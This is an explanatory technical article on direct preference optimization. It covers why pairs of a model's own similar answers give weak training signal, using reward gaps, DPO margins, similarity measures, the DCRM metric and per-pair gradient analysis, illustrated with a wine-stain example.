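# Weak training signal from a model's own answer pairs in preference learning

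## How a model is trained on pairs of its own answers

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on a very large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate example answers that people wrote or selected. Preference learning usually comes after both. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and shifts probability from the worse answer towards the better one. Example answers show the model only what a good reply looks like, but a pair also shows it what to avoid, provided the two answers differ in something that matters.

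The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to people's choices, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be held in memory at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, with a single loss and no separate reinforcement learning step. Most work on same-policy pairs uses DPO.

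A same-policy pair is two answers to one prompt sampled from the same model, usually the one being trained ("policy" is the field's word for a model that produces answers). Many papers use the term "on-policy" instead. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses it for pairs from the model being trained or from a recent checkpoint, which is a copy saved earlier in the run. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, prefer "same source", which also covers pairs from any other single model.

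### Sampling, scoring and pairing

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one token at a time from those probabilities. Running the same prompt twice therefore usually produces two different answers. How much they differ depends partly on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw.

A judge then compares the answers. In the basic DPO procedure, the judge is a person. Reward models and general-purpose language models are cheaper judges, and in self-rewarding training the model judges its own answers. The better answer becomes the chosen one and the worse answer the rejected one, and the pair goes into the training set.

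Methods differ in how many answers they sample and which ones they pair. The simplest, in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), samples two answers per prompt at temperature 0.7 and uses a comparison model called PairRM to choose between them. Huang and Goyal sampled five answers, scored each with a reward model called ArmoRM, and kept the highest and the lowest. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each opening and used all six possible pairs. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents on pairs of trajectories, which are full records of an agent's steps on a task. It pairs the two best-scoring trajectories with the two worst, giving up to four pairs per task, and drops pairs with equal scores, which left about 21,000 pairs.

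Methods also differ in when they generate the pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses an online loop, in which the current model generates new candidates throughout training and a language model labels the selected pairs. This keeps the data close to what the current model would produce, but it requires a judge throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a less demanding compromise, which is to generate one batch of answers before training starts and train on it. The model then changes during training, so by the end the pairs no longer quite match what it would produce.

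A small example will serve from here on. The prompt asks how to get a fresh red wine stain out of a cotton shirt, and the model has produced three answers:

- Answer A says to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and work in some dish soap. The reward model gives it 1.2.
- Answer B gives the same advice in nearly the same words but leaves out the cold rinse. It scores 1.0.
- Answer C takes a different approach, which is to let the stain dry and bleach the shirt later. It scores −0.8.

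The reward gap of a pair is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The gap is 0.2 for pair A–B and 2.0 for pair A–C.

### From a reward gap to a training loss

To get from scores to preferences, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

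where r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a coin toss. For pair A–B the gap of 0.2 gives about 0.55, and for pair A–C the gap of 2.0 gives about 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing.

If people chose this way, 45 out of 100 labels on pair A–B would name B as the better answer, but only about 12 out of 100 on pair A–C would name C.

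DPO starts from the aim of RLHF, which is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, normally the supervised fine-tuned version from which training starts. The size of the penalty depends on a number called beta (β). This problem has an exact solution, in which the best possible model gives an answer y the probability

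π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the probabilities:

r(y) = β · log[π_best(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt and so share the same Z, and when one reward is subtracted from the other, Z drops out. Put what is left into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training (π) in the place of the best possible one, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

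loss = −log σ( β·log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

The expression inside the outer brackets is the DPO margin. It equals beta times the increase in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same quantity for the rejected answer. Training lowers the loss by increasing this margin.

Beta sets how far the model has to move to produce a given margin. Rho (2025) explains in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that, for the same reward gap, a small beta goes with a larger change in the model and a large beta with a more conservative one. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. At that value, the log-probability of A has to rise by 20 relative to that of C for the DPO margin of pair A–C to reach 2.0. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* uses 0.01, which requires a rise of 200. An answer's log-probability is a sum over all its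 tokens, so in a long answer even a large total change can be small per token.

The DPO loss doesn't include the rewards. DPO receives only the two texts and a label, and the label has the same form for "A beats B" as for "A beats C". When many people label the same pair, the share of labels that disagree reflects the size of the reward gap. With 55 votes for A and 45 for B, the average loss is lowest at a DPO margin of 0.2, which equals the reward gap. A reward model with fixed scores always picks A, so this information is lost. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that with such deterministic labels, DPO keeps raising the margin instead of settling at a target. The loss therefore doesn't stop the margin for A–B from growing past 0.2.

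The DPO loss does not depend on where the answers came from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as an advantage, because the answers can then come from another model. It also notes as a weakness that no theorem links a fall in the DPO loss to a rise in expected reward. Training on a model's own pairs is therefore a choice about data, and experiments are needed to tell whether it is a good one.

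### Three quantities called "margin"

Anyone who reads more than two papers on this subject will find the word "margin" attached to different things. Three of them matter here.

The reward gap, also called the explicit or external reward margin, is the difference between the scores the judge gives the two answers in a pair. Once the judge has scored the answers, the gap doesn't change as the model trains. Rho's method depends on this. It first trains a reward model, then freezes it and uses the fixed gaps to decide how much weight each pair gets.

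The DPO margin, which many papers call the implicit reward margin, depends on the model being trained and changes at every step. It starts at zero for every pair because the model and its reference are identical at that point. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that all pairs therefore start with the same weight in the DPO update. The starting loss is also the same for A–B and A–C, at log 2 (about 0.693). Huang and colleagues include beta in the implicit margin while Rho leaves it out, so two papers can report values that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred for the same model and pair.

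The log-probability gap is the difference between the log-probabilities that one model gives the two answers. Computing it requires neither a judge nor a second model. The reference model's gap is fixed before training begins, while the gap of the model being trained changes during training. The DPO margin is beta times the difference between the two gaps, with the reference model's gap subtracted from the trained model's, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* writes the loss this way.

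An example with invented numbers for pair A–C shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the reference model gives A a log-probability of −120 and C a log-probability of −115, which makes it much more likely to write C, the worse answer. After some training at beta 0.1, A has fallen to −121 and C to −119.

| Quantity for pair A–C | Before training | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 2.0 | 2.0 |
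| Log-probability gap, reference model | −5 | −5 |
| Log-probability gap, model in training | −5 | −2 |
| DPO margin | 0 | 0.3 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.554 |

C is still about seven times as likely as A, even though the loss has fallen and the DPO margin has risen, which would look like success on a training chart. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the loss can keep falling while the model still prefers the wrong answer if the reference model leans strongly enough towards that answer. Answer A has also become less likely than it was at the start, a fall in the chosen answer's probability that is usually called likelihood displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same thing in a real run on a small model, Pythia-410M, where the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers can both drop while the gap between them widens.

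A perfectly trained model would have a DPO margin equal to the reward gap on every pair, but in practice the two can differ widely. *Less is More* (2025) compared them across a dataset, using a DPO-trained model to compute the DPO margin, and found only a weak correlation. Huang and colleagues give a case in which the reward model scored the chosen answer 6.2 points above the rejected one, while the language model's implicit rewards put it 5.5 points below. The rejected answer was the correct one, so the implicit rewards ranked the pair correctly.

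Confusing the two margins can make compatible training advice look contradictory. Some papers recommend training on pairs with large margins and others on pairs with small ones, but Huang and colleagues note that the first group means the reward gap and the second means the DPO margin. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) combines both recommendations in a score that rises with the quality gap and falls as the estimated DPO margin grows.

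### When the two answers hardly differ

Pair A–B illustrates the difficulty. Two samples from one model often share their plan, wording and mistakes, which leaves the judge little basis for choosing between them. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) described this problem early, in *RLCD*, for methods in which a language model rather than a person compares two answers to the same prompt. They argued that such answers are often so close in quality that errors in the labels can drown out the signal. In their example, a user wants help insulting somebody. Both answers go along with it, and the judge gives them probabilities of 0.422 and 0.577 of being the better one. In Bradley-Terry terms, that is a reward gap of about 0.3, close to that of A–B. This preference was at the 60th percentile for strength in their data, so more than half of the pairs had a weaker one. The judge was LLaMA-7B, a weak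 model even then, and a better judge would make fewer mistakes. Their remedy was to give the model two contrasting prompts so that the answers differed more.

Later work with DPO had similar results. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and built pairs from different parts of the reward range. It found that training on pairs with small reward gaps worked poorly, although no type of pair left the model worse than it was before preference training.

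Even when the judge is right that A is better than B, the two texts are nearly identical, so the model can learn only from the few places where they differ, in this case one missing rinse. That could make the pair nearly worthless, or it could make it unusually precise, since no other difference distracts from the rinse.

Many experiments, however, favour same-policy data. Huang and Goyal compared several sources of pairs and found that a model's own answers generally trained it best. But their pairs were the best and worst of five samples, so they resemble A–C more than A–B. A recipe that samples only two answers can't choose a pair this way, and two answers drawn at random from A, B and C would be A and B one time in three.

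## Measuring how alike the two answers are

### Why one model's samples resemble each other

Answers A and B are similar because the model sampled both from the same probabilities, and only the random draws differed. If the first word is "Blot" with probability 0.9 and "Soak" with probability 0.1, two answers begin with the same word 82% of the time. As long as their words match, the probabilities for the next word are also the same, so the answers stay identical until a draw gives them different words.

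A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 0.7, the 0.9 for "Blot" becomes about 0.96, and two answers share their first word 92% of the time. At 2.0, it becomes 0.75, and they share their first word 62.5% of the time. Raising the temperature increases the contrast between answers, but it also makes unlikely tokens more common, many of which are bad, and the text becomes incoherent if the temperature is high enough.

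Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much a model's answers to the same query vary. They took 100 open-ended queries, such as a request for a social media motto, and drew 50 answers to each from every model they tested, at temperature 1.0. A separate network turned each answer into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a query exceeded 0.8. More randomness increased variety only a little. At temperature 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the top one, 61.2% of pairs were still above 0.8.

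Post-training, meaning the supervised fine-tuning and preference learning that follow pretraining, narrows the range of answers further. Kirk and colleagues had already reported this for RLHF. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models from stage to stage, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The average cosine similarity between answers was 0.68 in the pretrained model and 0.88 or 0.89 in the finished models. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. On grade-school maths problems the score was 1.3.

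Whether a model lost more of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning or in DPO depended on its training data. One Olmo version, trained on reasoning traces from only two teacher models, lost 62% of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO. A version trained on broader data lost 38% and then 23%. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) also found that answers were strikingly alike after supervised fine-tuning and that DPO added only modestly to this. It traces the similarity back to pretraining. In one experiment, a Llama base model was fine-tuned on a small dataset whose only metaphor about time compared it to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model did not use the sandwich metaphor, and it wrote about a river in 48% of its answers.

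The first batch of same-policy pairs is therefore already narrow before DPO starts, since it usually comes from the supervised fine-tuned model. Later rounds sample from a model that DPO may have narrowed further.

Some of the narrowing comes from the preference labels. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes this to "typicality bias", annotators' tendency to favour text that feels familiar. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer answers that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, so even a reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would pass the bias on. Collapse should not be assumed everywhere, however, because the same paper reports that some fine-tuned models are more varied than the text they are meant to match.

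Similar answers also limit which preferences annotators can express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that when the candidate answers were too alike, standard methods failed to learn preferences that differ between people, even on the most obvious disagreements about values. Prompting for deliberately different candidates improved the learning of these preferences.

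### What each measure picks up

How alike the samples look depends heavily on the measure. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers per question from three stages of one model family and grouped them by Jaccard overlap, which normally counts shared words. The base model's ten answers formed 9.28 groups on average, and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO they still formed 8.01, so almost every answer counted as different from the others. Karouzos and colleagues counted fewer than two distinct answers in 16. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also counted different things, and that difference matters more when choosing a measure for preference pairs.

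Token edit distance, the simplest measure, is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one answer into the other. It requires no model. But a small edit can reverse the advice, as in "Bleach the shirt" and "Never bleach the shirt", and a complete rewording can leave it unchanged. The second case is common. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a finished one, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Edit distance would have risen as the stories became more alike. It also grows with length, so two long answers look further apart than two short ones.

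The log-probability gap under the reference model takes almost no extra computation, because sampling already produces the log-probabilities. Its absolute value serves as the distance. However, two texts with nothing in common can have the same probability. Answers A and C, at −120 and −115, are 5 apart even though one protects the shirt and the other may ruin it. Length also affects the gap, since every additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability.

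Cosine similarity comes closer to meaning. The vectors can be the hidden states of the model being trained (the internal numbers it computes for each token, usually averaged over the answer or read off at the last token) or the output of a separate embedding model. For vectors u and v, the similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

It is hard to know what similarity score counts as high. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated queries score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to one question will score higher than that simply because they share a topic, vocabulary and format. They examined pairs of the original responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half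 of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7. Between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm decided which ideas were different.

A model's answers to the same prompt are still similar. With 15 newer models and a set of metaphor prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original report. The original same-prompt pairs also passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But a score of 0.8 on a single pair is weak evidence that the two answers make the same point, and filtering preference pairs at that threshold will discard some with real differences in content.

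None of these three measures reflects which answer is better. The reward gap does, but its scale depends on the reward model. The gap of 2.0 for pair A–C would be enormous on ArmoRM, where average gaps for chosen pairs are around 0.03, so thresholds don't carry over between reward models. The gap is also least reliable for close pairs, where it matters most. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments on each of 500 answer pairs and compared them with the scores of language models, reward models and judges. The scores matched human judgments noticeably less well on pairs that people considered similar in quality.

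Judges' behaviour can also indicate how alike two answers are. Ties and split votes among human judges suggest a small reward gap. Reward models almost never produce exact ties, so the practical substitute is to ask a second judge. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five public DPO datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of them, an independent reward model agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers suggest near-identical answers as one reason, and note that the fifth dataset, which consists of code, had less of the problem, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. However, judges may also disagree because their tastes differ. For example, two very different metaphors may split a panel evenly because half the readers prefer river imagery. Preference variance, which is computed from the judge's probabilities across all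 the pairs for one prompt, has the same limitation.

### DCRM, a combined measure

Huang and Goyal put three of these figures into one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + |log-probability gap| + 1).

The log-probability gap comes from the reference model, and the 1 prevents division by zero. The numerator is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins, minus 0.5 for chance. When reward gaps are as small as ArmoRM's, the numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the reward gap. The reward gap represents the differences worth learning and the denominator represents all differences, so a high DCRM means much of what separates the two answers is useful.

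The idea came from a pilot in which Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs where a Gemma model always supplied the chosen answer and a Mistral model the rejected one. Gemma's answers contained more emojis and bold text, and LLaMA-2 began using more emojis too. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat prompts, fell from 10.43% to 8.99%.

The main experiments used DPO to train three small chat models on answers to 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Its last column is the percentage, corrected for length, of AlpacaEval prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4's.

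| Training pairs | Edit distance (tokens) | Log-probability gap | Reward gap | DCRM × 100,000 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | – | 12.57 |
| Own answers, largest reward gap of five samples | 427 | 32 | 0.0282 | 4.54 | 22.36 |
| Own answers, highest DCRM | 370 | 24 | 0.0252 | 5.94 | 22.41 |
| Llama-3-8B, largest reward gap of five | 427 | 74 | 0.0201 | 1.82 | 19.59 |
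| Gemma-2-9B, largest reward gap of five | 370 | 92 | 0.0170 | 2.87 | 15.89 |
| Mistral-7B, largest reward gap of five | 526 | 159 | 0.0213 | 1.59 | 15.49 |
| Gemma and Mistral, one sample each | 542 | 226 | 0.0203 | 1.13 | 14.13 |
| Gemma and Mistral, largest reward gap | 495 | 258 | 0.0378 | 2.21 | 16.20 |
| Gemma and Mistral, highest DCRM | 458 | 143 | 0.0327 | 2.58 | 16.82 |
| Gemma and Mistral, one sample each, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.0102 | 0.43 | 13.26 |

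LLaMA-2's own pairs were closer in text than the Gemma–Mistral pairs and much closer in log-probability, but they had a larger reward gap (0.0282 against 0.0203), and the model trained on them was far better (22.36 against 14.13). So pairs can be close in text without having a small reward gap. The reward gap can also change while the distances stay the same. The last row uses the same texts as the row with one sample each, but marks Gemma's answer as chosen even when it scored lower. That reverses about 30% of the labels and halves the average reward gap.

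The comparison between own and mixed pairs is seriously confounded, though, because Huang and Goyal selected the own pairs from five samples but used the mixed pairs without selection. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst of five samples is about twice that between two random samples. On that assumption, two random answers from LLaMA-2 would have differed by only about 0.014, less than the mixed pairs did. The own pairs' larger reward gap may come entirely from this selection.

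An additional run partly separates the two. Huang and Goyal selected the mixed pairs in the same way as the own pairs, choosing the pair with the largest reward gap from five Gemma and five Mistral answers. The gap rose to 0.0378, well above that of the own pairs, but the win rate reached only 16.20. Selection therefore explains about a quarter of the own pairs' lead in LLaMA-2. The same step closed about three fifths of the lead in LLaMA-3.2-1B and a little under half in Gemma-2B. The rest could come from the closeness of the own answers or simply from their being the model's own. Using a single source can't explain it alone, at least for LLaMA-2, because pairs drawn only from Gemma or only from Mistral did slightly worse than the selected mixed pairs.

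A cleaner test of closeness keeps the pool of answers fixed and changes only the rule for pairing them. Huang and Goyal call their rule best-of-N², because N answers give N × N possible pairs. It picks the pair with the highest DCRM, while the usual rule picks the pair with the largest reward gap. The chosen pairs have a somewhat smaller reward gap but more similar texts. The win rate rose in all six comparisons. For own pairs, it rose by 0.05 points in LLaMA-2, 1.05 in Gemma-2B and 1.97 in LLaMA-3.2. For mixed pairs, the gains were 0.62, 1.73 and 2.81 over mixed pairs selected by reward gap alone. The 0.05 gain is negligible, and Huang and Goyal suspect that LLaMA-2's answers are too similar to offer much choice of pairs. Sampling eight answers instead of five raised LLaMA-2's score from 22.41 to 23.35.

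Choosing pairs by closeness alone helps very little. When the formula left out the reward gap and picked the closest pair, LLaMA-2 reached 14.81, not much above the 12.57 it started with. Like A–B, these pairs lose the useful difference along with the noise. Dropping only the log-probability gap gave 22.10, and dropping only the edit distance gave 24.04, better than the full formula. Other models showed no such gain, so this one may not mean much, but using either distance alone seems to give most of the benefit of using both.

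Across all training runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The correlations for its parts were −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability gap and 0.43 for the reward gap. DCRM's correlation was weaker on two other chat benchmarks, at 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench. The gains levelled off above a DCRM of about 7.5 on the table's scale.

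DCRM also doesn't measure how good the answers are. A pair of excellent answers can have the same gap and distance as a pair of mediocre ones. Pairs from the larger Llama-3-8B had about half the DCRM of LLaMA-3.2-1B's own pairs (3.81 against 7.53), yet LLaMA-3.2-1B scored higher after training on the Llama-3-8B pairs than on its own (27.81 against 22.80).

Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini identify the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 pairs. In LLaMA-2's own pairs, 42% of the differences were relevant to quality and favoured the chosen answer. The share was 40% in the mixed pairs and 36% when Gemma's answer was always the chosen one. In every case, more than half of the differences were irrelevant to quality or favoured the rejected answer.

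The distances change with the model. The same Mistral pairs have an average log-probability gap of 159 under LLaMA-2 and 245 under Gemma-2B. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a pair's value also depends on the model, and that a pair that helps one model can harm another. They estimated each pair's influence, meaning how much a training step on it would lower the loss on held-out pairs. The third of pairs with middling influence was the most useful. Training on the lowest third raised the held-out loss, and training on the highest third led to overfitting.

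Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with only a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a faster measure. The DPO margin of a partly trained model requires no gradients and had a correlation of 0.67 with influence in that model. It can't be used for the first selection, however, because every margin is zero before training starts.

### Checking a set of pairs

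A check on new data can be as short as this table, which applies the measures to the three possible pairs from the stain example. The rewards and the log-probabilities of A and C are the same as before. The other inputs, a log-probability of −112 for B and a second judge's verdict on each pair, are invented.

| | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Second judge agrees on the winner | no | yes | yes |
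| Edit distance | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| Log-probability gap, as a distance | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| DCRM | 0.0029 | 0.0068 | 0.0066 |

1. Start with the reward gap and the second judge. Pair A–B has a small gap and the judges disagree, so it needs more labels or should go. If the rule for pairing picks extremes, compute the gap for random pairs as well, because the selected pairs alone will make the model look more varied than it is.
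2. Among pairs with similar reward gaps, prefer the closer texts. A–C and B–C are practically level here, and A–C has the better chosen answer, which DCRM doesn't take into account.
3. Read a sample of the pairs that are left. A cosine similarity of 0.78 is ordinary for two answers to one question and doesn't reveal that C recommends bleach. The reader should be able to name the difference that earned the higher score, and it should be one worth teaching.

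The order matters because if B had differed from A by only three tokens and 1 in log-probability, the A–B pair would have had a DCRM of about 0.010 and ranked first, ahead of two pairs on which the judges agree.

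## Working out what a single pair teaches the model

### The gradient for one pair

A model's parameters are the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. Each training step changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one preference pair, the chain rule gives this direction in two steps.

Write m for the DPO margin, so that the loss is −log σ(m). The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin in turn depends on the parameters only through the two log-probabilities under the model in training, because the reference model is frozen. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is its score vector, which lists, for every parameter, how fast the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. If g_c is the chosen answer's score vector and g_r the rejected one's, the gradient of the margin is β(g_c − g_r). The bracket is the score difference,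 d. Multiplying the two parts gives

gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−m) · d.

A gradient descent step with learning rate η changes the parameters by η · β · σ(−m) · d. The pair therefore moves the parameters in the direction d, and σ(−m), a weight between 0 and 1, scales the size of the change.

Every margin starts at zero, so pairs A–B and A–C both start with a weight of 1/2. If the model learns less from A–B, the reason must be a difference in d. A wrong label only reverses the sign of d, so a mislabelled pair produces an equally large update in the wrong direction.

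The weights diverge later in training, falling to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and rising to 0.88 at a margin of −2. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) warn in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO may for this reason update strongly on similar or mislabelled pairs, since an overfitted model can easily rank them worse than the reference model does. This can happen, but the weight never exceeds 1, twice its starting value, while the length of d can differ between pairs by a much larger factor.

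### Which tokens count

An answer's score vector, like its log-probability, is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the key sentence in answer A is "Blot the stain, rinse it well in cold running water and work in some dish soap", and in answer B it is "Blot the stain and work in some dish soap".

Both answers begin with "Blot the stain". These tokens and everything before them are the same, so their vectors are identical and the subtraction cancels them. The model therefore learns nothing from the pair about how good or bad a shared opening is.

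The next token is a comma in A and "and" in B. The text before it is the same in both, so the two tokens' probabilities come from a single set. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and turns the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. To make the comma more likely, training raises its logit and lowers all the others in proportion to their probabilities. Making "and" less likely does the reverse, lowering its logit and raising all the others in proportion to their probabilities. When the two changes are added, the effects on all other tokens cancel, so training raises the comma's logit, lowers that of "and", and leaves the rest unchanged.

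*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and M tokens are equally likely. In units of the hidden state's squared length, the two token vectors have an inner product of −1/M and squared lengths of (M − 1)/M. With ten likely tokens, these are −0.1 and 0.9, so the angle between the vectors is slightly more than 90 degrees. The chosen token therefore becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended.

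The words about the cold rinse appear only in A, so nothing cancels them. "Work in some dish soap" appears in both answers, but after different text. The model's hidden states at those words are similar but not identical, so the vectors only partly cancel. The remainder can cause trouble, as the next sections show.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* gives a programming example of the same overlap. The task is to find the largest number in a list, and the right answer is max(xs). The wrong answer min(xs) misses the main point because it picks the smallest number instead. Another wrong answer, max(0, max(xs)), finds the largest number but wrongly adds a lower bound of zero. Most of its score vector matches that of the right answer, so d contains little more than the mistaken bound.

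*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* tested whether such near misses teach the model less. For a student model with 14 billion parameters, the researchers drew a fixed pool of wrong answers from each of several source models, then kept either those to which the reference model assigned high probability or those to which it assigned low probability. The low-probability answers trained the student better for every source. In one case, the student solved 63.14% of held-out coding problems, compared with 61.88% when trained on the high-probability answers. The gain is small, and the test is indirect because it uses an answer's probability as a proxy for how much its score vector overlaps with the chosen answer's.

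### How fast the margin grows

For a small step, the change in the margin is the inner product of the margin's gradient, βd, and the change in the parameters:

change in margin ≈ βd · (η · β · σ(−m) · d) = η · β² · σ(−m) · |d|².

With the starting weight of 1/2, this becomes η · β² · |d|² / 2. The length of d is squared because a shorter d both shortens the step and makes the margin less sensitive to a step of any given length.

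To connect this with similarity, expand the square:

|d|² = |g_c|² + |g_r|² − 2 g_c · g_r.

If both score vectors have length 1, this equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The table uses invented cosines of 0.9 for pair A–B and 0.1 for pair A–C. These are cosines between score vectors, so they needn't match the cosines between text embeddings given earlier.

| | A–B | A–C |
|---|---|---|
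| Cosine between score vectors | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Squared length of d | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Length of d | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Length of the gradient at beta 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| Margin gained in one step, divided by η | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The gradient for A–B is three times smaller, and its margin grows nine times more slowly.

A wider margin is only useful if the answers improve. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* gives an identity for this, which takes the inner product of the DPO step and an estimate, made from the same two answers, of the direction that raises expected quality. For a same-policy pair at the start of training, with score vectors of equal length, the identity simplifies to

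β/8 · reward gap · |d|².

The reward gaps are 0.2 for A–B and 2.0 for A–C, so the products are 0.04 and 3.6. A step on A–C should therefore improve quality 90 times as much as a step on A–B. The factor of 90 is only illustrative, because an estimate from two answers is crude and the cosines are made up. But the formula shows that the two weaknesses of a similar pair, a small reward gap and a small score difference, multiply each other.

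In a real training run, the slowdown depends on the other pairs. Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. If every pair in the dataset is like A–B, Adam makes up for much of the gradient's lost length, but it also enlarges any label noise. In a mixed dataset, pairs like A–C supply most of the batch's gradient, so A–B has little effect on the update. Real score vectors also differ in length, and long answers tend to have longer ones because each vector is a sum over the answer's tokens.

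### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The margin formula can't give a negative number, so a small enough step always widens the pair's margin. The chosen answer's own log-probability has no such protection. Taking the inner product of each score vector with the step gives

change in chosen ≈ C · (|g_c|² − g_c · g_r)

change in rejected ≈ C · (g_c · g_r − |g_r|²),

where C stands for η · β · σ(−m). Each answer's change depends on the other answer's score vector, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The chosen answer loses probability whenever the inner product exceeds its own squared length.

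If the chosen answer's score vector has length 1, the rejected answer's has length 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.9, their inner product is 1 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. In units of C, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 and the rejected answer's by 1.35 − 2.25 = −0.90. Both fall, but the rejected answer's falls further, so the gap between them widens by 0.55.

If the lengths are swapped, both answers become more likely, the chosen one by 0.90 and the rejected one by 0.35. That would be a poor result if the rejected answer were dangerous. If the lengths are equal, the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely at any cosine below 1. So the chosen answer becomes less likely only if the cosine is high and the rejected score vector is longer than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected vector is often longer.

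Shared words that follow a difference can produce this kind of imbalance. Suppose two answers match except for one word in the middle, where the chosen one says to rinse in cold water and the rejected one says hot. Yuan and colleagues analysed such pairs in a model that learns its logits directly, and assumed that every later word is more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. The words before the difference keep the same probability. "Cold" gains 1 unit of log-probability if it and "hot" were equally likely to begin with, but every later word in the chosen answer becomes less likely. If each later word has a probability of 0.7 after "cold" and 0.5 after "hot", and only one other word is possible at each position, it loses 0.12 units. Nine such words together lose more than "cold" gains.

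Training raises the probability of the later words in the chosen answer and lowers the probability of the same words in the rejected one. A word that is already likely has a short score vector, so the upward push is weaker than the downward push. Because the contexts are so alike, the downward push also acts on those words in the chosen answer.

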